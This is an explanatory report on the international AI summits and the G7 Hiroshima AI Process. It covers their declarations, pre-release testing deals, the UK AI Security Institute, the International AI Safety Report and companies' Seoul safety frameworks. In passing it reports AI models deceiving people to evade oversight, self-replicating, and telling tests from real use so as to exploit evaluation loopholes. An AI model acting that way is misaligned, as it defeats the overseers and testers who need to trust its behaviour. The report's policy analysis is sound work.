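# The AI Safety Summits and the G7 Hiroshima AI Process: scope, participants and priorities

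## What the AI summits and the Hiroshima Process are and how they began

The AI summits are a series of international meetings on artificial intelligence that governments have hosted at Bletchley Park in England (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026), with Geneva to follow in June 2027. The Hiroshima Process, officially the Hiroshima AI Process or HAIP, is the G7's work on advanced AI. The G7, an informal group of seven large industrial democracies, launched it at its annual summit in Japan in May 2023. The process has produced a Code of Conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI and a scheme in which those organisations report publicly on how they follow it. Britain announced the first AI summit within weeks of the Hiroshima launch and held it that November. The two forums include many of the same governments, and neither makes law.

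### Why both began in 2023

In late 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that writes text and answers questions on request. It is a form of generative AI, which produces text, images or music from a user's instructions. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), the British government had by 2022 settled on a "pro-innovation" policy, under which existing regulators would regulate uses of AI lightly and nobody would regulate the technology itself. ChatGPT strengthened the suspicion that this was not enough. Other governments felt similar pressure. In May 2023 the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that creators were accusing AI tools of scraping their material without permission, and that OpenAI's chief executive had told US lawmakers that week that regulating AI was essential.

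The G7 leaders discussed AI over lunch on 19 May 2023, the first day of their three-day summit in Hiroshima. *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023), a Japanese-language record of the summit from Japan's Cabinet Office, describes a session of about 80 minutes that also covered the world economy and trade. The leaders agreed there that their ministers should promptly start discussing generative AI, under the name "Hiroshima AI Process", and report back within the year. The American Presidency Project, a US archive of official documents, reproduces the communiqué, which gives this mandate in a long paragraph on digital policy that also covers the metaverse and quantum technology. The leaders suggested five topics for the talks, none of them weapons or loss of human control: governance, intellectual property including copyright, transparency, foreign information manipulation including disinformation, and responsible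 use.

Britain announced its summit eighteen days after the communiqué and started from a different worry. The UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), cited a warning from the previous week in which dozens of experts had likened the danger from AI to that of pandemics or nuclear weapons. The summit would consider the risks of AI, "including frontier systems", and how countries could reduce them together. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it on the day he met President Biden in Washington. Throughout, the press release also promoted Britain as a place for AI business, citing new London offices for OpenAI and Anthropic, Palantir's choice of Britain as its European headquarters for AI, and the speed with which Britain could act outside the European Union.

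The idea of a British AI summit was older than ChatGPT. Ritchie and colleagues trace it to a House of Lords committee that in 2018 proposed a global summit in London by the end of 2019, though on the ethical deployment of AI. The committee considered the real risks of AI "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. By 2023 the subject had changed more than the ambition to host a summit. Britain had no law on the development of the most capable models when it invited others to discuss their dangers. The government elected in 2024 promised one but had not yet delivered it when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025.

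British officials presented their summit as building on the G7 talks. Over the summer of 2023 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that sets policy standards, surveyed the G7 members and published the results in a stocktaking report, *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). The G7's digital ministers met online on 7 September, welcomed the report and committed to creating a code for developers in a statement issued that day (G7, 2023). On 30 October the G7 leaders published the Code of Conduct and wrote that they looked forward to the British summit (G7, 2023), which opened two days later.

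### Frontier risk and broader social wellbeing

Frontier AI means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day. As the technology improves, older models stop qualifying, and those at the frontier in November 2023 are no longer there. This definition is based on the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which also includes some narrow systems with dangerous capabilities. The G7 instead uses the term "advanced AI systems" for the most advanced generative systems and foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many purposes). In practice the two terms cover much the same products.

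Frontier risk is severe harm from the most capable models. It can come from misuse, such as using a model to mount a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon, or from loss of human control. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), republished by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, ministers described models that might evade human oversight by deceiving people or by replicating themselves without permission.

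Broader social wellbeing covers the other public concerns: rights, bias, jobs, children, health, education, the environment, and access to AI for poorer countries. Several of these involve sharing benefits as much as preventing harm, which is one reason governments of countries without leading AI companies often care more about them.

The two concerns overlap, for example on disinformation. At Hiroshima the G7 leaders listed it with copyright among the everyday problems of generative AI. Six months later the governments at Bletchley Park named it as a risk that frontier systems might amplify. A campaign of fabricated videos before an election is a problem for democratic rights whichever model made the videos, but it also becomes a frontier concern if the newest models make such campaigns much cheaper or more persuasive. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues,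 2025) draws the same line and recommends that the summits concentrate on how advanced AI worsens such problems, leaving the general problem of misinformation to others.

### Who sets the agenda

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. Six of the seven first met in 1975 at Rambouillet in France, after the oil crisis, and Canada joined a year later. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026), the G7 has no legal existence and no permanent secretariat. Each calendar year, one member holds the presidency, hosts the leaders' summit, organises and pays for the ministers' meetings, and decides which outsiders to invite. It also sets the year's priorities, as the Banque de France notes. Japan presided in 2023, Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026, and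 the United States takes over in 2027.

The G7's attention to AI varies with the priorities of the country holding the presidency. Japan made generative AI a theme in 2023. Under Canada's presidency in 2025, the leaders' statement on AI focused on prosperity, above all on getting small and medium-sized businesses to adopt the technology. France declared global economic imbalances its priority for 2026. Among the leaders' texts from the Évian summit that the French Foreign Ministry lists, the closest to AI is a call for a safer digital space for minors.

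The G7 has no permanent secretariat, so the OECD, which does, has handled its administrative work on AI between presidencies. The OECD began with 20 founding countries in 1960 and now has 38 members across Europe, the Americas and Asia-Pacific. It wrote the 2023 stocktaking report, and it built and runs the public reporting scheme at the G7's request. The G7 leaders also asked for help from the Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada started and the OECD now hosts.

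The AI summits have even less formal structure. No treaty or charter created them, and they have no fixed membership. Each host has sent the invitations and chosen the theme, which the summit's title reflects. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit", France an "AI Action Summit" and India an "AI Impact Summit". Seoul was a partial exception, since Britain co-chaired it with South Korea.

Velasco and colleagues, a large group of governance researchers who consulted organisers of the earlier summits, call the series "improvised" and want more structure. They propose a small core team that stays on from one summit to the next, and a committee of past, present and future hosts. They also propose two tracks, one where the countries and companies with the most capable models would discuss how to govern them, and another where a wider group would discuss the public benefits of AI. They argue that no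 other forum deals specifically with the most capable systems, so a summit that covers every subject gives up its unique role. They concede that a summit devoted to risk alone may look too negative and leave out the opportunities. A broad agenda attracts more countries, so a body that wants worldwide legitimacy has some reason to accept the loss of focus. So far, each host has decided how broad its own summit should be.

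### Declarations, commitments and reports

The summits and the Hiroshima Process have produced declarations, voluntary commitments and a reporting scheme. These outputs differ in who makes the promise and in what outsiders can check.

A declaration is a text that governments endorse at a meeting to state shared intentions. It is not legally binding, even when it uses strong verbs such as "resolve" and "affirm". Before the Paris summit, the Council of the European Union asked member states to approve the draft statement as an "NBI", or non-binding instrument (*Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence*, 2025). Three days before the summit opened, it was still circulating a minor change to the title (*Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025).

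A voluntary commitment is a public promise, by a company or a government, with no legal penalty for breaking it. The best-known example came from Seoul, where companies promised to publish a safety framework, meaning a policy on which risks they test for, what level of risk they find intolerable and what they will do if a model reaches it. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is the official record, and officials have since added more names to it. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has an entry with the same title (2024) that lists sixteen organisations and classes the text as proposed but "not yet enacted". That label fits a bill better than this text, which no parliament is going to enact. The text's force depends on how a company's customers, staff and governments respond to a broken promise.

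*Documents of Achievement*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, reproduces the Code of Conduct, in which the G7 offers "voluntary guidance" to developers "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". So the G7 meant the Code as an interim measure, at least in 2023. A company takes on a voluntary commitment only when it endorses the Code.

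The Reporting Framework, a questionnaire on the Code's eleven actions, lets outsiders see what such an endorsement means in practice. Organisations choose whether to answer, and the OECD publishes their answers. The French Foreign Ministry describes the framework as a mechanism "to certify AI actors" that apply the Code successfully, which seems too generous. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* mentions no certificate, only structured questions through which organisations describe their own practices. Publication has some value because readers can see when an answer is evasive, but they still depend on the company's account of itself.

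A law differs from all of these because it binds people who never agreed to it, and because a court or regulator can punish a breach. The G7 ministers left each member to decide whether to legislate. In September 2023 they wrote that jurisdictions might apply the principles through anything from legal frameworks to voluntary commitments. The governments already disagreed about regulation, so they probably needed this flexibility to reach agreement. The leaders had partly acknowledged the disagreement in May, when they wrote that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members". Non-binding texts can still influence stricter ones. Velasco and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on commitments from the earlier summits.

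### The meetings up to October 2026

Much of the G7 chronology below follows *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society organisation that belongs to the process's community of partners. The chronology includes G7 meetings that advanced the process or were among the G7's annual summits. The Friends Group is the set of countries, inside and outside the G7, that have declared support for the process.

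| Date | Place | Official title | Main document and subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–21 May 2023 | Hiroshima | G7 Hiroshima Summit | Leaders' communiqué: start of the Hiroshima Process |
| 7 September 2023 | Online | G7 Digital & Tech Ministers' meeting | Ministers' statement: plan for a code |
| 30 October 2023 | Joint statement | G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process | Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct: advanced AI developers |
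| **1–2 November 2023** | **Bletchley Park** | **AI Safety Summit** | **Bletchley Declaration: frontier AI** |
| 1 December 2023 | Online | G7 Digital & Tech Ministers' Meeting | Comprehensive Policy Framework: principles and code together |
| 15 March 2024 | Trento | G7 Industry, Technology and Digital Ministerial | Ministerial declaration: monitoring the Code |
| **21–22 May 2024** | **Seoul** | **AI Seoul Summit** | **Seoul Declaration: safety, innovation, inclusivity** |
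| 13–15 June 2024 | Apulia | G7 leaders' summit | Communiqué: support for a reporting scheme |
| 15 October 2024 | Cernobbio | G7 Tech and Digital Ministerial | Ministers' statement: results of the reporting pilot |
| **10–11 February 2025** | **Paris** | **AI Action Summit** | **Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI: access and sustainability** |
| 27–28 February 2025 | Tokyo | First in-person Friends Group meeting | Launch of the Partners' Community |
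| 16–17 June 2025 | Kananaskis | G7 leaders' summit | Statement on AI for Prosperity: business adoption |
| 9 December 2025 | Montréal | G7 Industry, Digital and Technology Ministerial | Ministerial declaration: continued use of the reporting scheme |
| **February 2026** | **New Delhi** | **AI Impact Summit** | **Leaders' declaration: access and development** |
| 15–16 March 2026 | Tokyo | Second in-person Friends Group meeting | Action Plan 2026: the group's work |
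| May 2026 | France | G7 digital ministers' meeting | Ministerial declaration: digital policy |
| 15–17 June 2026 | Évian-les-Bains | G7 leaders' summit | Leaders' call: online safety of minors |

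## The Bletchley Park summit of 2023 and its declaration on frontier AI

The first AI summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 people attended, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). They included ministers, company executives, academics and some representatives of civil society. Britain had published five objectives for the summit in September. Four concerned safety, mainly of frontier AI, and the fifth was to show how safe AI could do good around the world.

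On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. Ritchie and colleagues call it the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed.

### What the governments declared

In the first of the Declaration's ten paragraphs, the governments write that AI could "transform and enhance human wellbeing, peace and prosperity" if people design and use it safely. In the second, they note that AI is already used in housing, employment, education, health and justice. They want to expand its use in public services, food security, clean energy and the protection of biodiversity.

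The third paragraph is about harm in those same areas of daily life. The governments list human rights, fairness, accountability, human oversight, bias, privacy and data protection as matters that need attention, and warn about deceptive content. They call all of these "critically important", but in this paragraph they respond by welcoming the work of other international forums.

The Declaration's fourth paragraph, its longest on any single kind of risk, covers frontier AI. The governments define frontier AI relative to the best models of the day, and they expect danger from deliberate misuse and from problems of control, where a system does something other than what people intended. They write that nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes the risks hard to predict, and they are especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. In the Declaration's best-known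 phrase, they warn of potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", but they give no probability or date and do not mention extinction. They affirm the "urgency" of dealing with everyday harms and rank frontier risks higher only by the adverb in "especially urgent", their description of the need to understand those risks better.

The declaration's next three paragraphs assign responsibilities. The governments say countries should cooperate and consider the value of "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, a phrase close to Britain's domestic policy. They promise to intensify their cooperation on frontier risks in particular, including through further AI Safety Summits, and welcome policies that would help developing countries build AI capacity. They say companies that develop frontier systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety,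 which includes testing those systems. They "encourage" these companies to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, but do not require them to.

The declaration's agenda, in its eighth paragraph, has two parts. The governments will identify the risks that concern them all and build shared scientific evidence about those risks. Each country will also develop its own risk-based policies, with help from others "as appropriate". These policies should cover transparency from developers, ways to measure and test models, and expertise inside government. The agenda sets no deadline or minimum standard, so a government could do very little and still claim to follow it.

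The governments introduce both parts as their agenda "for addressing frontier AI risk". The agenda has no separate item for bias, privacy or development, which the declaration names a few paragraphs earlier. It connects to these issues only through a clause that places the shared evidence within a wider effort to understand AI's effects on society. In the last two paragraphs, the governments agree to support a research network on frontier AI safety and to continue their dialogue, with another meeting in 2024.

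### Present harms and missing voices

Critics objected to this emphasis before the summit opened. On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to Sunak, calling the summit "a missed opportunity". Cantwell-Corn (2023) set out their case in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, written for Connected by Data, which campaigns for public influence over data and AI. The group coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress (TUC), Britain's federation of unions, and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO.

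The signatories objected to the summit's subject and its guest list. They argued that most people meet AI's harms "in the here and now", when an algorithm fires them or a lender rates them lower because of their postcode. They said artists and small businesses were losing out as a few large companies gained power. These companies built the frontier systems under discussion and, they wrote, wanted to shape the rules for them. They also said the government had involved civil society only in a "selective and limited" way. Kate Bell of the TUC said unions had been denied proper representation.

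The signatories argued that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future risks. This argument is more convincing for some risks than for others. A regulator with the power to inspect a hiring algorithm could use similar powers on a frontier developer, but its inspections would reveal little about whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

Kamala Harris, then US vice president, took up the same theme in a speech at the American embassy in London on the summit's first day. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity and "demand global action". She then asked whether other harms were not also existential for the people who suffer them, such as an older man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm or a father imprisoned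 because facial recognition misidentified him. AI safety, she argued, had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk". She also announced a US AI Safety Institute and called for legislation, arguing that without strong oversight some companies put profit before public wellbeing. She joined the summit the next day, and her government had already signed its Declaration.

The British government replied in its summary of the summit that work on frontier risks "is not mutually exclusive" with work on existing harms. It reported that many participants wanted governments to tackle present harms with the same energy. It pointed to other forums, including the Council of Europe, which was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights, and the Hiroshima Process. It also announced an £80 million programme for responsible AI in Africa with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others. On the guest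 list, the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) records a minister's claim that officials had consulted hundreds of British stakeholders beforehand and led "an inclusive public dialogue".

The government's reply about the summit's subject was reasonable, since a two-day meeting cannot cover everything and several other bodies were already working on bias and rights. Its reply about the guest list was weaker, because consultation beforehand is not the "equal seat at the table" that the signatories wanted. The government named the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK as hosts of these discussions. They are two national academies, a research institute and a trade association for technology companies, and none represents workers.

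### Testing models before release

On the second day a smaller group of governments and companies agreed on safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names the European Union and ten countries: the G7 members plus Australia, South Korea and Singapore. The companies included Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. China had endorsed the Declaration the day before, but neither its government nor any Chinese company was part of this group.

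The group agreed that testers should examine frontier models before and after release, above all for capabilities that threaten national security or public safety. Each government would ensure that outsiders evaluated the models developed in its own country, and would share the results, where it safely could, with other countries where companies planned to release those models. According to the chair's summary, the companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models, but nobody defined "appropriate". The agreement also did not specify how long before release testers would get a model or how much of it they could examine, and it gave no government the power to delay a release that worried its testers.

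Some participants suggested going further by turning voluntary commitments into law, testing models during training, and presuming a model dangerous until its developer had shown otherwise. The governments left these ideas for later summits.

*Safety first?*, published by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, about six months after the summit, reports that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had promised the UK's new testing institute early access to their models. But in 2024 the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter relayed a Politico investigation which found that only Google DeepMind had kept this promise. According to the investigation, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared models before release, and Anthropic had launched Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving the institute time to test it. Jack Clark, a co-founder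 of Anthropic, called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Politico relied partly on unnamed people, and outsiders had no register of tests to check its account against.

A year later Google also fell short. It had given the institute earlier Gemini models, as Fortune (2025) reported, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and told TIME that the institute received the model only afterwards. Within days Google offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Tests after a release can still improve a model's safeguards, but they come too late to inform the decision to release. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its safety pledges, relying mainly on the later Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting those commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the institute.

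By 2026 the US government was intervening directly. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the government had asked for time to assess the model's capabilities, then released it publicly on 9 July. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing their cyber capabilities. These interventions fit one part of the Bletchley agreement, since the government was checking models developed in its own country, but they owe much less to the companies' promises of 2023.

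### The UK institute and its change of name

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit to test advanced models and research their risks. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes it as a permanent successor to the Frontier AI Taskforce, an existing government team. The United States, Singapore and Google DeepMind agreed to work with the institute, whose first job was to prepare a testing process for the models due in 2024. Other governments later set up similar bodies, which formed a network after the Seoul summit.

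The institute was also part of the government's answer to its critics. In November 2023 ministers told Parliament that the institute would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to loss of control. On 14 February 2025 a new government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), the technology secretary, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications. His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025).

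Kyle said that the renamed institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had been on security from the start. Hogarth may be right about what the staff did, but ministers had described a wider remit in 2023. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who was among those alarmed by the change. The renaming withdrew one of the few concrete assurances given to the people who wrote to Sunak in 2023.

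### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley Park also supported a scientific report on frontier AI, which became the main product of the first part of their agenda. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning Canadian computer scientist, to lead it. The writers decide what goes into the report and make no policy recommendations. A panel nominated by governments and international organisations comments on drafts. A country that backs the report has therefore supported the work and usually named an adviser, but has not endorsed every finding.

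An interim edition appeared in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. Seventy-five experts contributed, and 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations nominated the panel, which included members from China and the United States. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) records disagreement over how fast AI would improve. Some contributors thought a slowdown by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress possible or likely. The contributors treated biased decisions, scams and privacy violations as existing problems, but disagreed about the likelihood of mass job losses, AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control. They found that every technical method for reducing the risks had limits.

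The first full edition, from January 2025, had 96 contributors, and the OECD joined the nominating bodies. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) separated well-established harms, such as sexual images made without consent and unreliable answers, from risks with only emerging evidence. Some of the experts thought the emerging risks were decades away, while others expected society-wide harm within a few years. The report also described an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may choose useless measures, but those that wait for proof may leave people unprotected.

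After the writing of this edition finished in December 2024, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3. Before publication, Bengio added a note admitting that one of the results had seemed out of reach to him until recently. His team issued two shorter updates between editions, in October and November 2025, because the field was moving too fast for an annual report, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

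More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominated panel members. The United States was no longer among them, though China stayed on the panel. The United States had commented on drafts but declined to back the final version.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was also narrower than the 2025 edition. It covered only "emerging risks" at the frontier and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. It kept the risk to jobs and added a section on risks to human autonomy, such as weaker critical thinking in people who rely on AI tools. It cited the Bletchley Declaration's passage on the frontier and left the broader concerns to other assessments, including one by a new UN scientific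 panel. The argument for this is that policymakers most need help where the evidence is thinnest, but the report now leaves out several of the present harms that the critics of 2023 wanted the summit to address.

Evidence of the remaining risks had grown. Criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real cyberattacks. Several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of late 2025 could not yet escape human control, though their relevant abilities were improving. Bengio said in an interview on the day of publication, Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), that AI was still advancing much faster than the means of managing its risks.

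One finding was that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release. This weakens the 2023 testing agreement even when a company hands over its model on time.

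## The Seoul summit of 2024 and the companies' safety commitments

Britain and South Korea co-chaired the second AI summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after the first at Bletchley Park, where governments had only encouraged companies to explain how they would measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. In Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish a policy explaining this by a fixed date. Three companies already had such a policy and nine more have published one since, and these policies have influenced laws in Europe and two American states. Ministers from 27 countries also promised to work out what level of danger was too high, but that promise has led to very little.

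### Three aims and three texts

The leaders in Seoul described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals". Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces the government texts that explain these goals. Safety meant guarding against the risks of present and future models, including frontier ones. Under innovation, ministers wanted small firms and universities to have easier access to AI resources, and they asked developers to consider energy use. Inclusivity meant sharing AI's benefits through digital literacy, joint research with developing countries and systems that reflect more of the world's languages and cultures.

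On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed on the Seoul Declaration and its annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent. The ten were the G7 members plus Australia, South Korea and Singapore, the same group that had agreed on safety testing at Bletchley Park. In the Declaration, they called for national rules on AI that work together across borders and backed the G7's Code of Conduct. The narrower Statement of Intent concerns the science of AI safety. In it, the leaders said they might share information about models and build tests together, and expressed a "shared ambition" for an international network of institutes.

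The next day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed on the longer Seoul Ministerial Statement. This wider group included India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. China joined the discussions but signed none of the three texts.

The Ministerial Statement has six paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity. The innovation and inclusivity paragraphs contain no targets or dates. On the second day, fourteen companies, including Google, IBM, Samsung and the South Korean internet company Naver, took up the wider agenda in a separate Seoul AI Business Pledge. Among other things, they promised to use AI to help socially vulnerable people but, according to TRT World's *Top AI firms pledge 'responsible' tech development*, gave no details of how.

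### The promise to define severe risk

The ministers did give themselves one task with a date, which was to identify the thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe unless someone reduced it. Their two examples of capabilities that could bring a model to such a threshold were meaningfully helping non-state actors make, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. They did not include cyberattacks among the examples, though these had especially worried the governments at Bletchley.

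The UK government said in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release from the summit's last day, that countries were agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said that companies would establish thresholds of risk beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would "set thresholds where risks become severe". The ministers' own wording was more cautious. They wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, academics and civil society, and that they had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit in France.

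No shared thresholds appear to have followed. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a Centre for Future Generations report on openly released models, found that the Paris summit had not produced a unified approach and that five months later there were no established common standards for advanced AI safety. As a result, according to the report, one company can judge a model too dangerous to release openly while another publishes a comparable one after minimal testing. Legislators have since required some developers to set thresholds, but each developer still sets its own.

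### What the companies promised

The sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the summit's first day. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had proposed safety policies of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. As Ritchie and colleagues note, the commitments drew on the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. The summit added promises from other companies to do the same.

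The full text, which AGORA reproduces, has three "outcomes" and eight numbered paragraphs. Five of these belong to the first outcome, that companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models. Each company promised to:

- assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced;
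- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds;
- set out what it would do if a model reached one;
- keep investing in its ability to do all this.

The second outcome is accountability inside the company, which has to assign roles and resources to the work. The third is transparency towards outsiders. Companies agreed to report publicly on how they carry out the first two, except for information that would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive details. They would share more of the withheld information with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

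The strictest commitment is in the fourth paragraph. If a company cannot keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it undertakes "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This covers development as well as release, so a company could not meet it by keeping a dangerous model for internal use. However, each company chooses its own thresholds, which determine how much the commitment restricts it. The text limits that choice somewhat by saying that companies should take advice from trusted outsiders, explain how they set the thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations. An observer should also be able to assess whether a model has exceeded a threshold.

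The companies kept the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided they publicly explained why. This condition became important when several of them rewrote their frameworks.

Bengio welcomed the promise to halt models that pose extreme risks but said that formal regulation would have to back up the commitments (Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). Beth Barnes, METR's founder, argued for international agreement on the "red lines" beyond which AI development would be unacceptably dangerous (Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*).

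### Who published a framework

The deadline was the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later. The UK government last added names to its official list on 7 February 2025.

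Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind met the deadline with frameworks they had adopted before Seoul. Most of the others took longer. In a November 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least twelve companies with frameworks and dated more than half of the announcements to 2025, which places them in the last six weeks before the deadline or after it. xAI had only a draft in February 2025 and released its final version in August.

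Nine days after the Paris summit opened, The Midas Project (2025), a technology watchdog, published grades for the sixteen original signatories. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of their commitments. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. Meta was among the ten even though it has a framework, so having one was not enough to meet the standard.

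By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published the safety framework they had promised, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices. If IBM and Samsung are also counted as having broken the promise, the total is eight, which matches the figure in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight include all three Chinese signatories and companies from the United States, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

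The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that two prominent signatories, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), had still not published the safety frameworks they had promised by June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, never signed the commitments.

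Mistral disputes how the institute grades companies. It releases its models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and adapt them. Mistral told Axios for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that its customers can therefore build in the safety controls they need, and that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe is itself a risk. This argument about how to make AI safe doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised. If anything, open release makes it more important to assess a model beforehand, because a company cannot recall weights that others have already copied.

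### What the frameworks contained

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), written for the research organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve published frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Commitments worded "we will" scored higher than those worded "we may consider". The median total was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 54%, so part of the shortfall came from companies not adopting practices that already existed.

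METR's comparison measures something simpler, whether a policy contains a given element at all. Three of its elements correspond closely to the core of the Seoul promise. Combining the two studies gives this picture of the frameworks in late 2025:

| Company | Score, Stelling and colleagues | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
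| Anthropic | 34% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | 16% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | 16% | No | No | Yes |
| Magic | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | 10% | No | Yes | No |
| Cohere | 8% | No | No | No |

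Six of the twenty signatories had a framework with all three elements. Even these six were hard to hold accountable. The Seoul text had asked companies to define how much risk they would tolerate in terms an outsider could verify, but every company scored below 25% on this. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.

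These scores need some caution because Stelling and colleagues set a deliberately aspirational standard and graded documents, so a careful company with a thin policy could score worse than a careless one with a long policy. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework. But the study's low marks for verifiability do not depend on the comparison with aviation. Outsiders cannot check whether a company has kept its Seoul promise if they cannot tell whether it has crossed its own threshold.

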